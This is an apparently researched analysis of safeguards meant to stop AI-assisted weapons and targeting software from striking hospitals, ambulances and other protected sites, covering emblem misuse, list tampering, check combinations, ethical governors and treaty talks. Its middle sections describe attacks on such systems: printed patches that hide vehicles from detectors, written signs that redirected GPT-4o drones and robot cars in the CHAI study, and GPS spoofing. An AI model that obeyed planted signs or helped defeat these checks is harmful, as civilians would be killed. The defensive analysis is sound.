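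Recorded misuse is much rarer than recorded violence against health care, but the counts do not show what share of emblems in use are false. They may also miss successful deceptions and include false allegations, since an army that has hit an ambulance has a reason to allege misuse.

### What an emblem is worth when some are false

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 vehicles, 100 are protected, and 60 of those display an emblem. If 2 percent of the other 900 display one falsely, there are 18 false emblems among 78 marked vehicles. A marked vehicle then has a 60 in 78 chance of being protected, or about 77 percent.

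| Unprotected vehicles with a false emblem | Real and false emblems | Chance that a marked vehicle is protected | Chance that an unmarked vehicle is protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60 and 0.9 | 98.5% | 4.3% |
| 2% | 60 and 18 | 77% | 4.3% |
| 20% | 60 and 180 | 25% | 5.3% |

Misuse greatly changes how strongly a visible emblem indicates protection, but it hardly affects what can be inferred from a missing one. At 2 percent misuse, a missing emblem lowers the chance that a vehicle is protected only from 10 percent to 4.3 percent, because 40 of the 922 unmarked vehicles are protected.

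The 0.1 percent row represents a signed emblem that is hard to copy, on the assumption that as many protected vehicles carry it as display a painted one. If only 10 of the 100 protected vehicles carried it, a vehicle with a signed emblem would still have a 92 percent probability of being protected, but the other 90 would have no emblem for the system to find.

Misuse may also rise once a safeguard is in use. An enemy who learns that drones turn away from every red cross has a reason to paint more false ones, so a misuse rate of 2 percent before deployment could become 20 percent afterwards.

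### Should a doubtful emblem stop an attack?

The military objection is that stopping for every emblem rewards cheating, because a side that breaks the law can easily protect itself with false emblems while its law-abiding opponent loses targets. Ambulance bombs make the objection more urgent, because soldiers at a checkpoint may have only seconds to react to a vehicle that keeps coming. The law allows them to defend themselves against an ambulance that is being used to attack them.

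The humanitarian argument against ignoring emblems is that it would kill protected people. Even at 20 percent misuse, a marked vehicle is two and a half times as likely to be protected as one picked at random. A force that struck every marked vehicle would hit 60 protected ones along with 180 others. Medics would have more reason to remove their emblems, as some in Ukraine have done. False emblems also endanger real ambulances. The ICRC reports that some have been attacked because earlier misuse had created mistrust.

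A doubtful emblem should lead to a hold unless there is an immediate threat. At 20 percent misuse, a system that stopped for every emblem would cause three needless delays for each protected vehicle it spared. Those delays matter little if the truck is parked and a person needs two minutes to study the video. If the truck is firing rockets, people may die because of a delay, but firing them is strong evidence of misuse. During a hold, the reviewer can still approve the attack if other evidence shows that the emblem is false.

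### Signatures and second sources

A signature makes an emblem harder to copy, but it cannot stop the rightful owner from abusing it. Liskij and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks launched from a protected computer and attackers who falsely claim that they found no emblem. If State A discovers State B's scout program, it could also defeat their tokens by running the program across a military computer and a protected one, so that the check succeeds for the wrong machine. The 0.1 percent in the example is thus an unmeasured assumption about what signatures might achieve.

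Checking emblems against a second, independent source can restore much of the trust lost to misuse. Suppose that half of the protected vehicles with emblems also match a movement plan filed in advance, but only 1 percent of the falsely marked vehicles do. At 20 percent misuse, about 32 vehicles would have both an emblem and a match, and 30 of them would be protected. A vehicle with both would therefore have a 94 percent chance of being protected, compared with 25 percent when judged by the emblem alone.

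The system should not require both an emblem and a matching plan, because it would then fail to recognize the other 30 protected vehicles that have emblems. The two sources also have to be independent, because a thief who steals an ambulance on its way to a registered pickup has both.

### Patterns that hide vehicles from detectors

Printed patterns can make an object detector overlook a vehicle. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tested such patterns on YOLOv3, an older detector they had trained to find cars from above. When they added the patterns to images digitally, average precision fell from 56 to between 6 and 11. Random patterns also lowered it, to between 20 and 40, so part of the drop came from covering or cluttering the scene.

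They then printed the patterns and filmed three cars from about 40 meters up. The best arrangement cut the detector's average confidence to between 20 and 34 percent of its usual level. Another arrangement, which had reduced confidence most in the digital test, left it at 43 to 75 percent. In drone footage from 60 meters, the figure was 21 percent in one test in the shade but 75 percent in one in the sun.

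These figures are changes in confidence, not shares of cars missed. If a detector normally scores a car at 0.9 and reports anything above 0.5, cutting that score to 30 percent of its value hides the car, but cutting it to 75 percent does not. Woo and Lee also had full knowledge of the detector, which an enemy may lack.

In an earlier experiment, described in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) put printed patterns meant to fool object detectors on and around a Jeep in the California desert and filmed it, mostly from about 120 meters. Digital patterns had cut one detector's average precision from 71 to 2, but the researchers found no video frame in which a printed one worked. In one digital example, resizing the pattern or the background to about 90 percent canceled the effect. The researchers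 used a single site and detectors only loosely suited to it, and judged some results by eye.

Camera height may explain much of the difference, since the Jeep was usually two to three times as far from the camera as Woo and Lee's cars. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) also found that the effect depends on distance, light, weather and season, but called such attacks a realistic threat. The risk is probably greatest for a low-flying drone that uses a publicly available detector.

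None of these studies tested ways to make a military truck look like an ambulance. The more immediate danger to civilians is a side effect seen in some of Hartnett and colleagues' digital tests, where a pattern also suppressed detections of real objects outside it. A family's car parked beside a camouflaged tank could disappear from an operator's display, even though radar still showed the tank. A pattern designed for a camera does not remove a vehicle's heat or radar echo, so comparing sensors is a good defense. If radar detects two vehicles and the camera program reports one, the software should show the disagreement and not report the area as clear.

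### Written signs that redirect drones and robots

Vision-language models can read the text in an image and may follow it as an instruction. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CHAI* on GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, a smaller open model. They knew each model's task and instructions but not its internal workings. The first three rows of the table give results on images they had not used to design the signs. The figures in brackets show how often the model gave the attacker's preferred answer without a sign.

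| Task | What the attacker wanted | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency drone landing | Land on a crowded roof instead of an empty one | 71% (0%) | 52% (22%) |
| Tracking from a drone | Accept a civilian car as a police car | 91% (0%) | 67% (15%) |
| Driving | Follow the sign instead of the safe action | 82% (2%) | 51% (33%) |
| Real robot car with printed signs | Drive on toward an obstacle | 88–93% (4%) | 42–54% (17%) |

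The police-car test comes closest to a false emblem. GPT-4o accepted a black civilian sports car as a Santa Cruz police vehicle because of the words on it. A model with the same weakness might accept an army truck as an ambulance if it had "ambulance" written on its side, although Burbano and colleagues did not test medical markings.

The robot car shows a different problem, in which a system recognizes a danger but does not act on it. GPT-4o identified that moving forward could cause a crash, then told the car to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe. A sign could similarly cause a drone to fail to respect a clinic it had correctly identified.

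Attackers can manipulate autonomous systems with objects as well as text. In *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024) designed objects that made navigation programs stop early or follow a route the attacker chose. The researchers had full access to the models.

GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 date from 2024, and newer models may resist such signs better. A buyer would need to test the drone's own model with signs in several languages, because Burbano and colleagues also succeeded with signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English.

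Filtering out all text would block these attacks, but it would also remove genuine evidence of protection. When an airstrike destroyed a theater sheltering civilians in Mariupol, Ukraine, in March 2022, the Russian word for "children" was written in huge letters on the ground outside. A safer rule lets writing add protection but never remove it. A sign reading "hospital" can trigger a hold, which no sign reading "proceed" or "military area" can release. As with emblem checks, an ordinary program outside the model should enforce this rule. False hospital signs would still cause false alarms, which a person would have to resolve.

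### False satellite positions

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the timing of faint signals, and a stronger false signal can mislead it. In 2012, a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys used false GPS signals to make a small civilian helicopter drone drop toward the ground during a test in New Mexico. Military receivers can use encrypted signals, which are much harder to fake, but jamming can still block them. The New Mexico test did not show how often such attacks succeed, and no success rate against targeting systems appears to be public.

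False positioning can defeat a no-strike list even when every entry is correct. Suppose a drone's receiver places it 300 meters east of its true position while its camera is aimed at a hospital. The software calculates the hospital's location from the drone's false position, so it also places the hospital 300 meters too far east, perhaps in an empty field. The list search then finds no conflict. Checking the actual aimpoint would probably have caught the error in Kunduz, but it would not catch this one because the aimpoint's coordinates are wrong.

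The cross-frequency emblem that Hinck and colleagues propose has the same weakness, because a weapon with a false GPS position would look up the wrong place in the database. The weapon should therefore hold fire when a beacon signals "protected" from a position where the database lists no site.

A drone can check its GPS position against its motion sensors, which need no outside signal but drift over time, and against landmarks in the camera's view. If these disagree by 300 meters, the software has to widen its search. In the earlier example, an aimpoint error of 300 meters instead of 10 would extend the search from 80 meters to 370. In a city, that area may contain so many protected sites that the crew has to establish the correct position before attacking.

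Jamming can also make an aid convoy's tracker report the wrong location. A mismatch between the reported location and the video is a reason to contact the convoy, but very weak evidence that the vehicles are hostile.

### Tampering with the list

Editing a no-strike list can endanger more people than painting over one emblem, because the change reaches every unit that uses the list. A deleted clinic also looks the same as one that was never listed. There appears to be no confirmed public case of an enemy altering such a list, but an insider or a hacker could do it.

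A digital signature lets a unit confirm that its copy of the protected-site list matches the one the coordinator issued, but it does not reveal whether someone altered the master list before the coordinator signed it. To catch that, the software needs a log that nobody can erase, recording the old and new values of each change, the time, the reason and the person responsible. The software can also compare each day's list with the previous one. If 30 of 20,000 entries have changed, a reviewer can read all 30, starting with deletions and moved coordinates near planned targets. New entries can take effect at once, while deletions wait for a second person's approval.

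OCHA's map step catches honest mistakes but not deliberately false entries, because an impostor will confirm them. To check for these, OCHA or the military could call the organization on a number already on file or compare the entry with recent images.

Public maps carry a similar risk, since anyone can edit OpenStreetMap. If targeting software compared its files with public maps, as experts proposed after the Minab strike, an army could relabel its barracks as a school. The edit history helps, because a label added years before the war is less likely to be a trick than one added last week. A recent label should still prompt a check, because new clinics open during wars.

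### Investigating misuse afterwards

Investigations can establish whether a particular emblem was false and, over time, how common false emblems are. The system should save the images, the position, the result of any signature check and its decision, so that investigators can later add their findings. Confirmed misuse should affect how a force treats the vehicle involved or the unit that used it, not how it treats every ambulance in the region.

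Investigators also need to record how they chose their cases. Suppose 500 marked vehicles pass through an area, and investigators examine the 50 most suspicious and find 10 false emblems. The misuse rate is 20 percent among the vehicles examined, but only 2 percent overall if the other 450 are genuine. A developer who applied the 20 percent figure to every marked vehicle would seriously underestimate how reliable emblems are.

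Investigation deters cheating only if punishment is likely. The Colombian officer was not punished, and those who attack protected people are unlikely to be punished either. In Global Issues' *An attack on healthcare every six hours* (2026), a WHO official says that of more than 10,000 verified attacks on health care, "not a single one has entered the accountability system."

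## Combining the checks and acting when in doubt

A clinic may be on the no-strike list but carry no emblem and look like an office from the air. Only one of the software's three checks would then raise an alarm, so developers must decide in advance how to combine conflicting results. They can trigger a hold when any one check raises an alarm, when at least two do, or when a weighted score that gives more weight to reliable checks passes a threshold.

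### A thousand targets and three checks

Suppose planners propose 1,000 targets, of which 5 are protected. The rates below are invented, because no army appears to have published real ones.

| Check | Protected sites it catches | Lawful targets it flags by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| List | 90% | 1% |
| Emblem | 30% | 0.5% |
| Judgment | 80% | 10% |

If any one alarm is enough to put a target on hold, a protected site is missed only when all three checks fail to flag it. If the checks fail independently, that happens to 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 1.4 percent of protected sites. With 5 protected sites per batch, a force would miss about one site in every 14 batches. The rule also puts about 113 lawful targets on hold. Together with the 5 or so protected sites, that makes about 118 holds, which take about 29 hours to review at 15 minutes each.

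A majority rule cuts review time to less than an hour and a half because it holds only one or two lawful targets. But it misses 20 percent of the protected sites, or one of the 5, which is twice as many as the list would miss by itself. Most of the missed sites are ones that the list caught and the other two checks did not.

The next table sorts the same 1,000 targets by which checks raised an alarm. The numbers are averages, so they include fractions.

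| Alarms from | Protected sites | Lawful targets | Chance that such a target is protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.07 | 882 | 0.008% |
| Judgment only | 0.28 | 98 | 0.3% |
| Emblem only | 0.03 | 4.4 | 0.7% |
| List only | 0.63 | 8.9 | 6.6% |
| Emblem and judgment | 0.12 | 0.5 | 20% |
| List and judgment | 2.52 | 1.0 | 72% |
| List and emblem | 0.27 | 0.04 | 86% |
| All three | 1.08 | 0.005 | 99.5% |

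A weighted score in effect estimates the values in the last column, so its results depend on the threshold. If the software held only targets that were more likely protected than not, it would miss 1.1 of the 5 sites, slightly more than the majority rule misses. A listed hospital with no other alarm would have a 6.6 percent chance of being protected, so the attack would go ahead.

A better threshold accounts for how bad each mistake is. The targets that only judgment flags include 350 lawful ones for every protected site, so holding them makes sense if wrongly bombing a protected site is more than 350 times as bad as delaying a lawful attack by 15 minutes. Few people would dispute that for a working hospital. With a threshold low enough to hold these targets, the weighted score holds the same targets as the any-one rule, which is simpler to test and explain.

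The comparison changes if reviewers are scarce, because the last target in the queue then waits for days. At 1,000 targets a day, roughly the pace of the first day in Iran, a force would need four reviewers working eight-hour shifts to keep up. Reviewers could start with the 20 or so targets that have a list or emblem alarm, which would take about five hours. Skipping the other 98 holds would save time, but those holds include the unlisted and unmarked clinics that only judgment can catch.

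Reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly release one in ten of the protected sites that the software correctly holds, the force hits about 0.49 such sites, seven times the 0.07 that all three checks miss. People who see 113 false alarms for every 5 real ones may well become that careless, so the judgment check's 10 percent false-alarm rate endangers protected sites as well as burdening staff.

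### Checks that fail together

The 1.4 percent figure assumes that sites missing from the list are no harder for the other checks to catch. That assumption fails if the judgment program uses the same old records and they bias its judgments. If the program catches only 30 percent of the sites missing from the list, the share missed by all three checks rises to 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 4.9 percent, or about 0.25 sites. The program might still catch 80 percent of all protected sites, so its overall score would not reveal the problem.

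Several checks can also fail at once when attackers act in haste. The listed hospitals that the Saudi-led coalition hit in Yemen also displayed a red crescent, according to Devitt and colleagues, but the attackers used neither the list nor the emblem in time.

To keep the judgment check independent, developers can run it on recent images without the target file, then compare its result with the file. They should also avoid training it on labels from the target database. A fourth check that draws on the same records would catch few additional sites.

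### Why a clear result authorizes nothing

In the example, a target that passes all three checks has only about a 1 in 12,600 chance of being protected. This does not by itself permit an attack, since the chance is low mainly because the planners did their work well and 995 of their 1,000 proposals were lawful. If careless planners proposed 100 protected sites among 1,000 targets, a target that passed the same checks would have about a 1 in 570 chance of being protected, even though the screen would show the same result.

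The system therefore needs positive evidence that a target is a military objective before it may strike, as Article 57 already requires. The presumption of civilian status supports this requirement, since finding no sign of protection does not show that a target is lawful. Holding fire when in doubt also makes practical sense because a person can reverse a mistaken hold but not a mistaken strike.

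Even in a weighted score, a check that finds nothing should lower the probability of protection only if it had a fair chance of finding something. A list entry alone would put that probability at 31 percent, and the two checks that found nothing lower it to 6.6 percent. If the camera was thermal and the emblem was painted, the emblem check's failure to find it should not affect the score.

A reviewer who lifts a hold on a listed hospital should likewise have to record new evidence, such as images of a firing position in the grounds, and confirm that a warning went out and expired. The lack of a visible emblem does not justify lifting the hold.

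### What a hold does in each kind of system

A planning tool can wait, since nothing happens to the target until a person acts. The software locks the target and keeps it locked if nobody answers. If the lock expired into approval after an hour, a target could be approved on a busy night without anyone reviewing it. The lock should apply to the place, not just the record, in case another office proposes the same building under a different number. If copies of the target list have already gone to ships and aircraft, the tool must send a recall and keep alerting staff until each recipient confirms it.

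A weapon in flight cannot stop and wait for a review. A loitering munition with 40 minutes of fuel can circle during a 15-minute review, but a cruise missile flying at 250 meters a second would cover 225 kilometers in that time. The missile has to abort instead, either by steering to an empty area chosen before launch or by disarming its warhead. Planners also need to check that area against the no-strike list, because an aborted missile could come down there.

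Losing contact makes it harder to decide whether to abort. If every lost link caused an abort, an enemy could defend any target with a jammer, but if the weapon ignored signs of protection whenever it lost its link, a jammer near a hospital would remove the hospital's last safeguard. One solution is to keep the existing approval in force for a short, fixed time after the link is lost, for the approved target only, and to abort if there is any sign of protection.

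The ICRC also wants users to be able to supervise a weapon that selects its own targets and deactivate it in time. A weapon that does not allow this should destroy or neutralize itself, with a backup that switches it off once it no longer serves its military purpose. The ICRC also argues that the law may require an attacker to use a different weapon if that weapon would let a person intervene and using it is feasible.

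A software agent can pause between actions but not always in the middle of one. An agent that stops halfway through rewriting a medical device's software may leave the device unable to start. It should work in small, reversible steps, and a hold should take effect at the next point where the system it is changing still works. The hold also has to reach any programs the agent has started on other machines. If each program's permission expires after a few minutes unless the operator renews it, a program that loses contact will stop by itself.

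### Arkin's ethical governor

Around 2009 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and two colleagues built a prototype of what they called an ethical governor. Arkin took the name from the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe speeds. The governor sits between the part of a robot that proposes actions and the part that fires the weapons, and handles each proposal to fire in six steps:

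1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
2. It retrieves the rules in force. Those from the laws of war stay in permanent memory, and changing them takes the permission of two people. Rules for the particular mission sit in a separate store.
3. It tests every prohibition. If one applies, it blocks the shot.
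4. It looks for an obligation, a mission rule that positively requires the attack. If it finds none, it blocks the shot.
5. It searches for a weapon and a release point that keep expected harm to civilians within a limit, which rises with the military importance of the target.
6. It lets the weapon fire or blocks it, and reports the reason for a block to the robot's planner and the operator.

Before any of this, the robot must be sure enough of what it is looking at. If λ is its certainty about the target and τ is the threshold set for the mission, the first four steps come to this:

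*permit* = (λ ≥ τ) and not (*F*₁ or *F*₂ or …) and (*O*₁ or *O*₂ or …)

Each *F* is a prohibition and each *O* an obligation. Under the middle term, a single prohibition stops the attack. Under the last term, an absence of alarms is never enough to permit it. The governor also rebuilds its evidence each time the robot proposes to fire, so an approval does not carry over to a new situation.

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one test, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral at a cemetery inside the permitted zone. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural site. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a full apartment building, and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the attack.

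The taxi example shows a weakness in the search. The algorithm starts with the most effective weapon and moves to a weaker one only if no release point is acceptable. It found an acceptable release point for the bomb, so it did not try the drone's missiles. In the test's made-up data, the missiles endangered civilians within 20 feet, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb. An attacker who must take all feasible precautions to minimize civilian harm should compare every suitable weapon before choosing one.

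The governor's main strength is that it can protect people with no emblem or list entry. The robot does not fire if its confidence that a man is a combatant is below the threshold. The governor's rules are also open to inspection, and whenever it blocks an attack, it gives a reason that a lawyer can check.

All of this depends on recognizing protected persons and sites, which the governor does not do. The simulation gave it correct labels, so the two tests measured respect for protected places, not recognition of them. A system that was wrongly confident about the white Corolla in Kabul would have passed the certainty test. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* describes this objection in general terms: a weapon must be reliable enough to direct attacks only at lawful targets, and states must test whether it is.

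Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, object that the governor attempts too much. Reasoning about everything the law permits, including proportionality, requires complex logic, which they think creates more chances for a fatal error. A designer also has to reduce military importance to a score from 1 to 5, and in the prototype a score of 5 allowed even high civilian harm. The prohibition on damaging hospitals still applied at that score, but the protection of families in an apartment building depended on the score a person entered.

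The prototype's influence on real weapons is unclear. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon meant to use it, and that developers of such projects get "little or no feedback".

### Minimally just AI

Galliott and Scholz propose a much smaller safeguard, which they call minimally just AI, or MinAI. Scholz later worked with Devitt on the PAUSE network. A MinAI weapon never chooses a target. People choose it through the normal process, and the weapon follows their order unless it finds a reason to stop:

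1. Planners send the weapon a target, along with any protected objects they already expect in the area.
2. As it approaches, the weapon looks for protected symbols, known protected sites, and signs of surrender.
3. If it finds one that nobody expected, it disobeys the order and switches to a failsafe, such as aborting.
4. It records what happened for later review.

The case for MinAI is that it can only prevent attacks. A false alarm spares a lawful target, and if it misses a hospital, the result is the same as with today's weapons. Parts of it need no new science, since programmers can load hospital coordinates into a missile and detectors can already find a clear red cross. Galliott and Scholz want governments and companies to share the code and training images openly, so that poorer countries can afford the safeguard and outsiders can look for its weaknesses. Article 36 of Additional Protocol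 I requires legal reviews of new weapons, and they also suggest making MinAI a recommended standard in those reviews.

**False reassurance** could cancel the benefit of MinAI, which leaves things no worse only if people check as carefully as before. In the worked example, if planners skipped the list because the weapon recognizes emblems and assesses scenes, they would let through 14 percent of protected sites instead of 1.4 percent. The ICRC holds that such technical features in autonomous weapons do not by themselves fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions, and that an attacker cannot use them to excuse skipping other measures.

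Enemies can exploit a weapon's response to protective emblems by painting red crosses on military trucks. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is illegal, that the Red Cross can help expose false sites, and that the weapon reacts only to unexpected emblems. Planners who have established that a cross is false can therefore still attack. This limits the cheating, but a false cross that appears after launch would still work.

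They are less convincing on two other countermeasures. They argue that if someone attacks the weapon's sensor in self-defense, the target is probably not humanitarian. But an air-defense unit protecting a city might jam a missile that is mistakenly heading for a hospital. On camouflage, they cite experiments in which altered stop signs fooled a program that classified cropped images but not a detector that had to locate the sign first. Woo and Lee's printed patterns have since lowered a detector's confidence outdoors, so whether camouflage can fool detectors is less settled than it seemed in 2018.

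The exception for expected emblems has a drawback. The officers who attacked the World Central Kitchen vehicles knew they were watching an aid convoy, so the logos would have been expected, and a MinAI weapon would not have reacted to them even if it could have read them in the dark. The design helps when the people who give the order fail to recognize what is there, but does little when they know and attack anyway.

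MinAI does little to protect unmarked people. If the Minab missiles had carried it with the military's existing records, they would have found no entry for the school and no red cross there. Galliott and Scholz expect weapons to recognize more things as AI improves, but for now MinAI works best for places that are already the most protected.

| | Ethical governor | Minimally just AI |
|---|---|---|
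| Who picks the target | The robot may | People |
| What it needs before an attack | Certainty about the target, no prohibition, and a rule that requires the attack | An order, and no unexpected sign of protection |
| If it cannot tell what the target is | Blocks the attack | Follows the order |
| Main way it fails | Confidently misidentifies a civilian | Misses someone who has no recognizable sign |

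The most important difference, shown in the third row, is that the governor applies the doubt rule, while MinAI leaves doubtful cases to the people who gave the order. A buyer could combine the two by fitting MinAI to the weapon and requiring the planning software to hold any target that lacks positive, recent evidence of military use. The machine would then not choose whom to attack, and uncertainty would still count against an attack.

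### Prohibiting some autonomous weapons and restricting others

Galliott and Scholz wrote partly against campaigners who wanted to keep AI out of weapons, and warned that a complete ban could block life-saving uses. The ICRC's proposal would not block those uses, because a missile that people aim, and that can only abort its attack, does not count as an autonomous weapon. A robot that had Arkin's governor and chose its own targets would count, and the ICRC would ban it if it attacked gatherings of soldiers, however good its rules were.

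The ICRC wants to ban not only autonomous weapons aimed at people but also those whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict, and explain. This would probably include systems that keep learning after activation, as well as some swarms. It would restrict the rest to targets that are military by nature, keep them away from civilians altogether, and limit how long, how widely, and how often they can strike. These limits would then be the main protection for civilians, and recognition software would be a backup for the rare case in which an ambulance strayed into the area.

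The United States largely prefers to let each country impose its own controls in line with existing law, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). This approach has some merit because the laws of war already apply and every state can review its own weapons. The ICRC says that a rigorous review should already lead to many of the limits it wants. But it adds that states disagree about what the existing rules require, and states that interpret them differently will approve different weapons.

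States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that by early September 2026, opposition from the two countries had raised doubts about an agreement. In October, a group of 50 states called for a strict mandate to negotiate, with 25 days of talks and a draft treaty text in 2027. Peru's ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons.

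The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia, and Israel were among those opposed. The parties agreed to hold further discussions and develop new rules within two years, but did not decide whether those rules would be binding. The Swiss chair called this a significant achievement, but the ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

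Some observers and former military officials told Farge that states should be ready to consider a process outside the convention, where a single country cannot block the result. Governments did this with anti-personnel mines. They tightened the convention's rules in 1996, but most states decided that this was not enough and banned the mines in a separate treaty the following year. Such a treaty binds only the states that join it, and some military powers still refuse to give up the mines before their potential adversaries do. The ICRC nevertheless credits the ban with a vast decrease in mine victims.

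## Measuring missed detections before and after deployment

The miss rates in the three-check example are hypothetical. Anyone who fields a real system needs measured rates and a limit to compare them with.

### Who decides how many misses are acceptable?

No treaty specifies how often a weapon or a targeting program may miss a protected site. In the United States, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, directs the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" but gives no numerical threshold. It calls for developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, and clarifies that this does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking.

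A miss rate is easier to judge as a number of missed sites than as a percentage. If a force expects its system to assess 2,000 protected sites in a campaign, a miss rate of 1 percent means about 20 missed sites, and a rate of 0.1 percent means about 2. The official who will be accountable for any deaths should set the limit on misses before testing starts. Otherwise the supplier's best result tends to become the standard.

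### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a system misses a share *p* of all protected sites. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers want the largest *p* that would still produce a clean run 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* trials with no misses, the 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is about 1 percent after 300 such trials and about 0.1 percent after 3,000. If the system misses some sites, the test has to be larger to support the same bound.

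| Misses found | Upper bound | Trials needed for "below 1%" | Trials needed for "below 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | about 475 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | about 630 | about 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | about 1,050 | about 10,500 |

Only protected sites count as trials for measuring missed detections, so a set of 3,000 images in which one in ten shows a protected site provides 300 trials. If 5 in every 1,000 proposed targets are protected, testers would have to go through 60,000 targets to find 300 protected sites by chance. They therefore have to collect examples of protected sites deliberately.

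A supplier can also get a misleading pass by repeating the test. A system that misses 1 percent of sites has about a 5 percent chance of missing none in a test of 300, but over 20 attempts its chance of at least one such result is nearly two in three. The buyer should therefore see the results of every attempt. Each round of fixes also requires new test sites, because a developer who has corrected a system on one set of images has in effect trained it on them.

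### Why near-identical images do not count

The formula is valid only if the result of one trial doesn't help predict the next. A drone camera that records 30 frames a second takes 300 pictures of an ambulance in ten seconds. Those pictures all show the same ambulance on the same road in the same light, so a detector that finds it in one frame will probably find it in the next.

Statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective number of trials. If testers take *m* images of each site, and results for the same site have a correlation of *ρ* (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always agree), then *n* images are worth only

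*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With 3,000 images of 100 hospitals, 30 of each, and a correlation of 0.8, the effective number is about 124. A run with no misses would then support a miss rate below 2.4 percent, rather than the 0.1 percent that 3,000 independent images would support. Testers cannot estimate *ρ* from such a run, because every result is the same, so the cautious choice is to count hospitals instead of images. With 100 hospitals, the limit is 3 percent. Even that may be too low if one ministry built them all to the same plan.

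The sites also have to be new to the model. When Li and colleagues built *WARBENCH*, they gave models the opening of each scenario and discarded the scenario if a model's continuation closely matched the historical record, suggesting the model remembered it. They also ran a statistical test for memorized text, but only on open models, because it requires a model's internal probabilities. A buyer of a closed model would have to ask the supplier for an equivalent check or use unpublished sites.

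### What an average can hide

Suppose a test covers 990 large hospitals and 10 clinics in ordinary houses. A system that finds every hospital and misses every clinic has a miss rate of 1 percent. Its buyer may accept that figure without learning that the system does not protect clinics.

The remedy is to report each class separately, with enough trials in each. Small groups support only weak claims. Only 10 of the *WARBENCH* scenarios, for example, come from the Americas. A model that broke no rule in 10 independent trials could still have a failure rate of up to 26 percent. (The 3/*n* shortcut gives 30 percent, because it is rough for so few trials.)

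Testing every combination of conditions this thoroughly is impractical. Eight classes of site and person, four regions, day and night, and damaged and intact surroundings make 128 combinations. At 300 trials each, the test would need 38,400 cases. A more realistic plan has at least 30 cases in each combination, or 3,840 in all, which also gives each class more than 300. Thirty trials without a miss support only the claim that the miss rate is below 10 percent, but 30 trials would very probably expose a combination in which the system usually fails.

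### A test plan

| Condition | What to include | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Hospitals, schools, small clinics, ambulances, aid convoys, wounded and surrendering people | A class that the system nearly always misses |
| Region | Countries and war zones absent from the training data | A model that works only where its developers trained it |
| Light and weather | The same sites by day, at night and through smoke or cloud | Emblems that the sensor cannot register |
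| Damage | Collapsed roofs, rubble, torn or dusty emblems | A detector that knows only intact buildings |
| Stale records | Barracks that became schools, with the old file left in place | A program that trusts the file over a recent image |
| Deception | False emblems, printed patterns, misleading signs, false satellite positions | A safeguard that an enemy can switch off |
| Equipment | The exact compressed model, processor, camera and data link that the force will field | Losses that tests on a large computer do not show |

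Developers can easily neglect the equipment row because they usually have a better version of the model in the laboratory. The small models in *WARBENCH* lost much of their legal compliance when compressed.

Detection accuracy also depends on the region. The first computer-vision models of Project Maven, the Pentagon program behind today's Maven Smart System, detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent. These figures are for models that are now old, and come from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026).

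### Scoring recognition and respect separately

In the next table, a complete system has handled 1,000 protected sites in an invented exercise.

| | Attack stopped | Attack went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| System recognized the site | 940 | 10 |
| System did not recognize it | 30 | 20 |

The system failed to recognize 50 of the 1,000 sites, a missed-detection rate of 5 percent. It recognized the other 950 but failed to respect 10 of them, or about 1.1 percent. A tester who counted only attacks would report a rate of 3 percent, and would credit the system with the 30 sites that it never recognized and spared for some unrelated reason, such as low fuel. Testers can fill in such a table only if the software records what it recognized before it decides what to do.

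To study the 10 failures of respect, testers give the system the correct label and then add pressure: a wanted commander inside the hospital, a deadline, an operator's order to proceed, or a lost radio link. Each case must differ because a fixed rule always gives the same answer to the same input.

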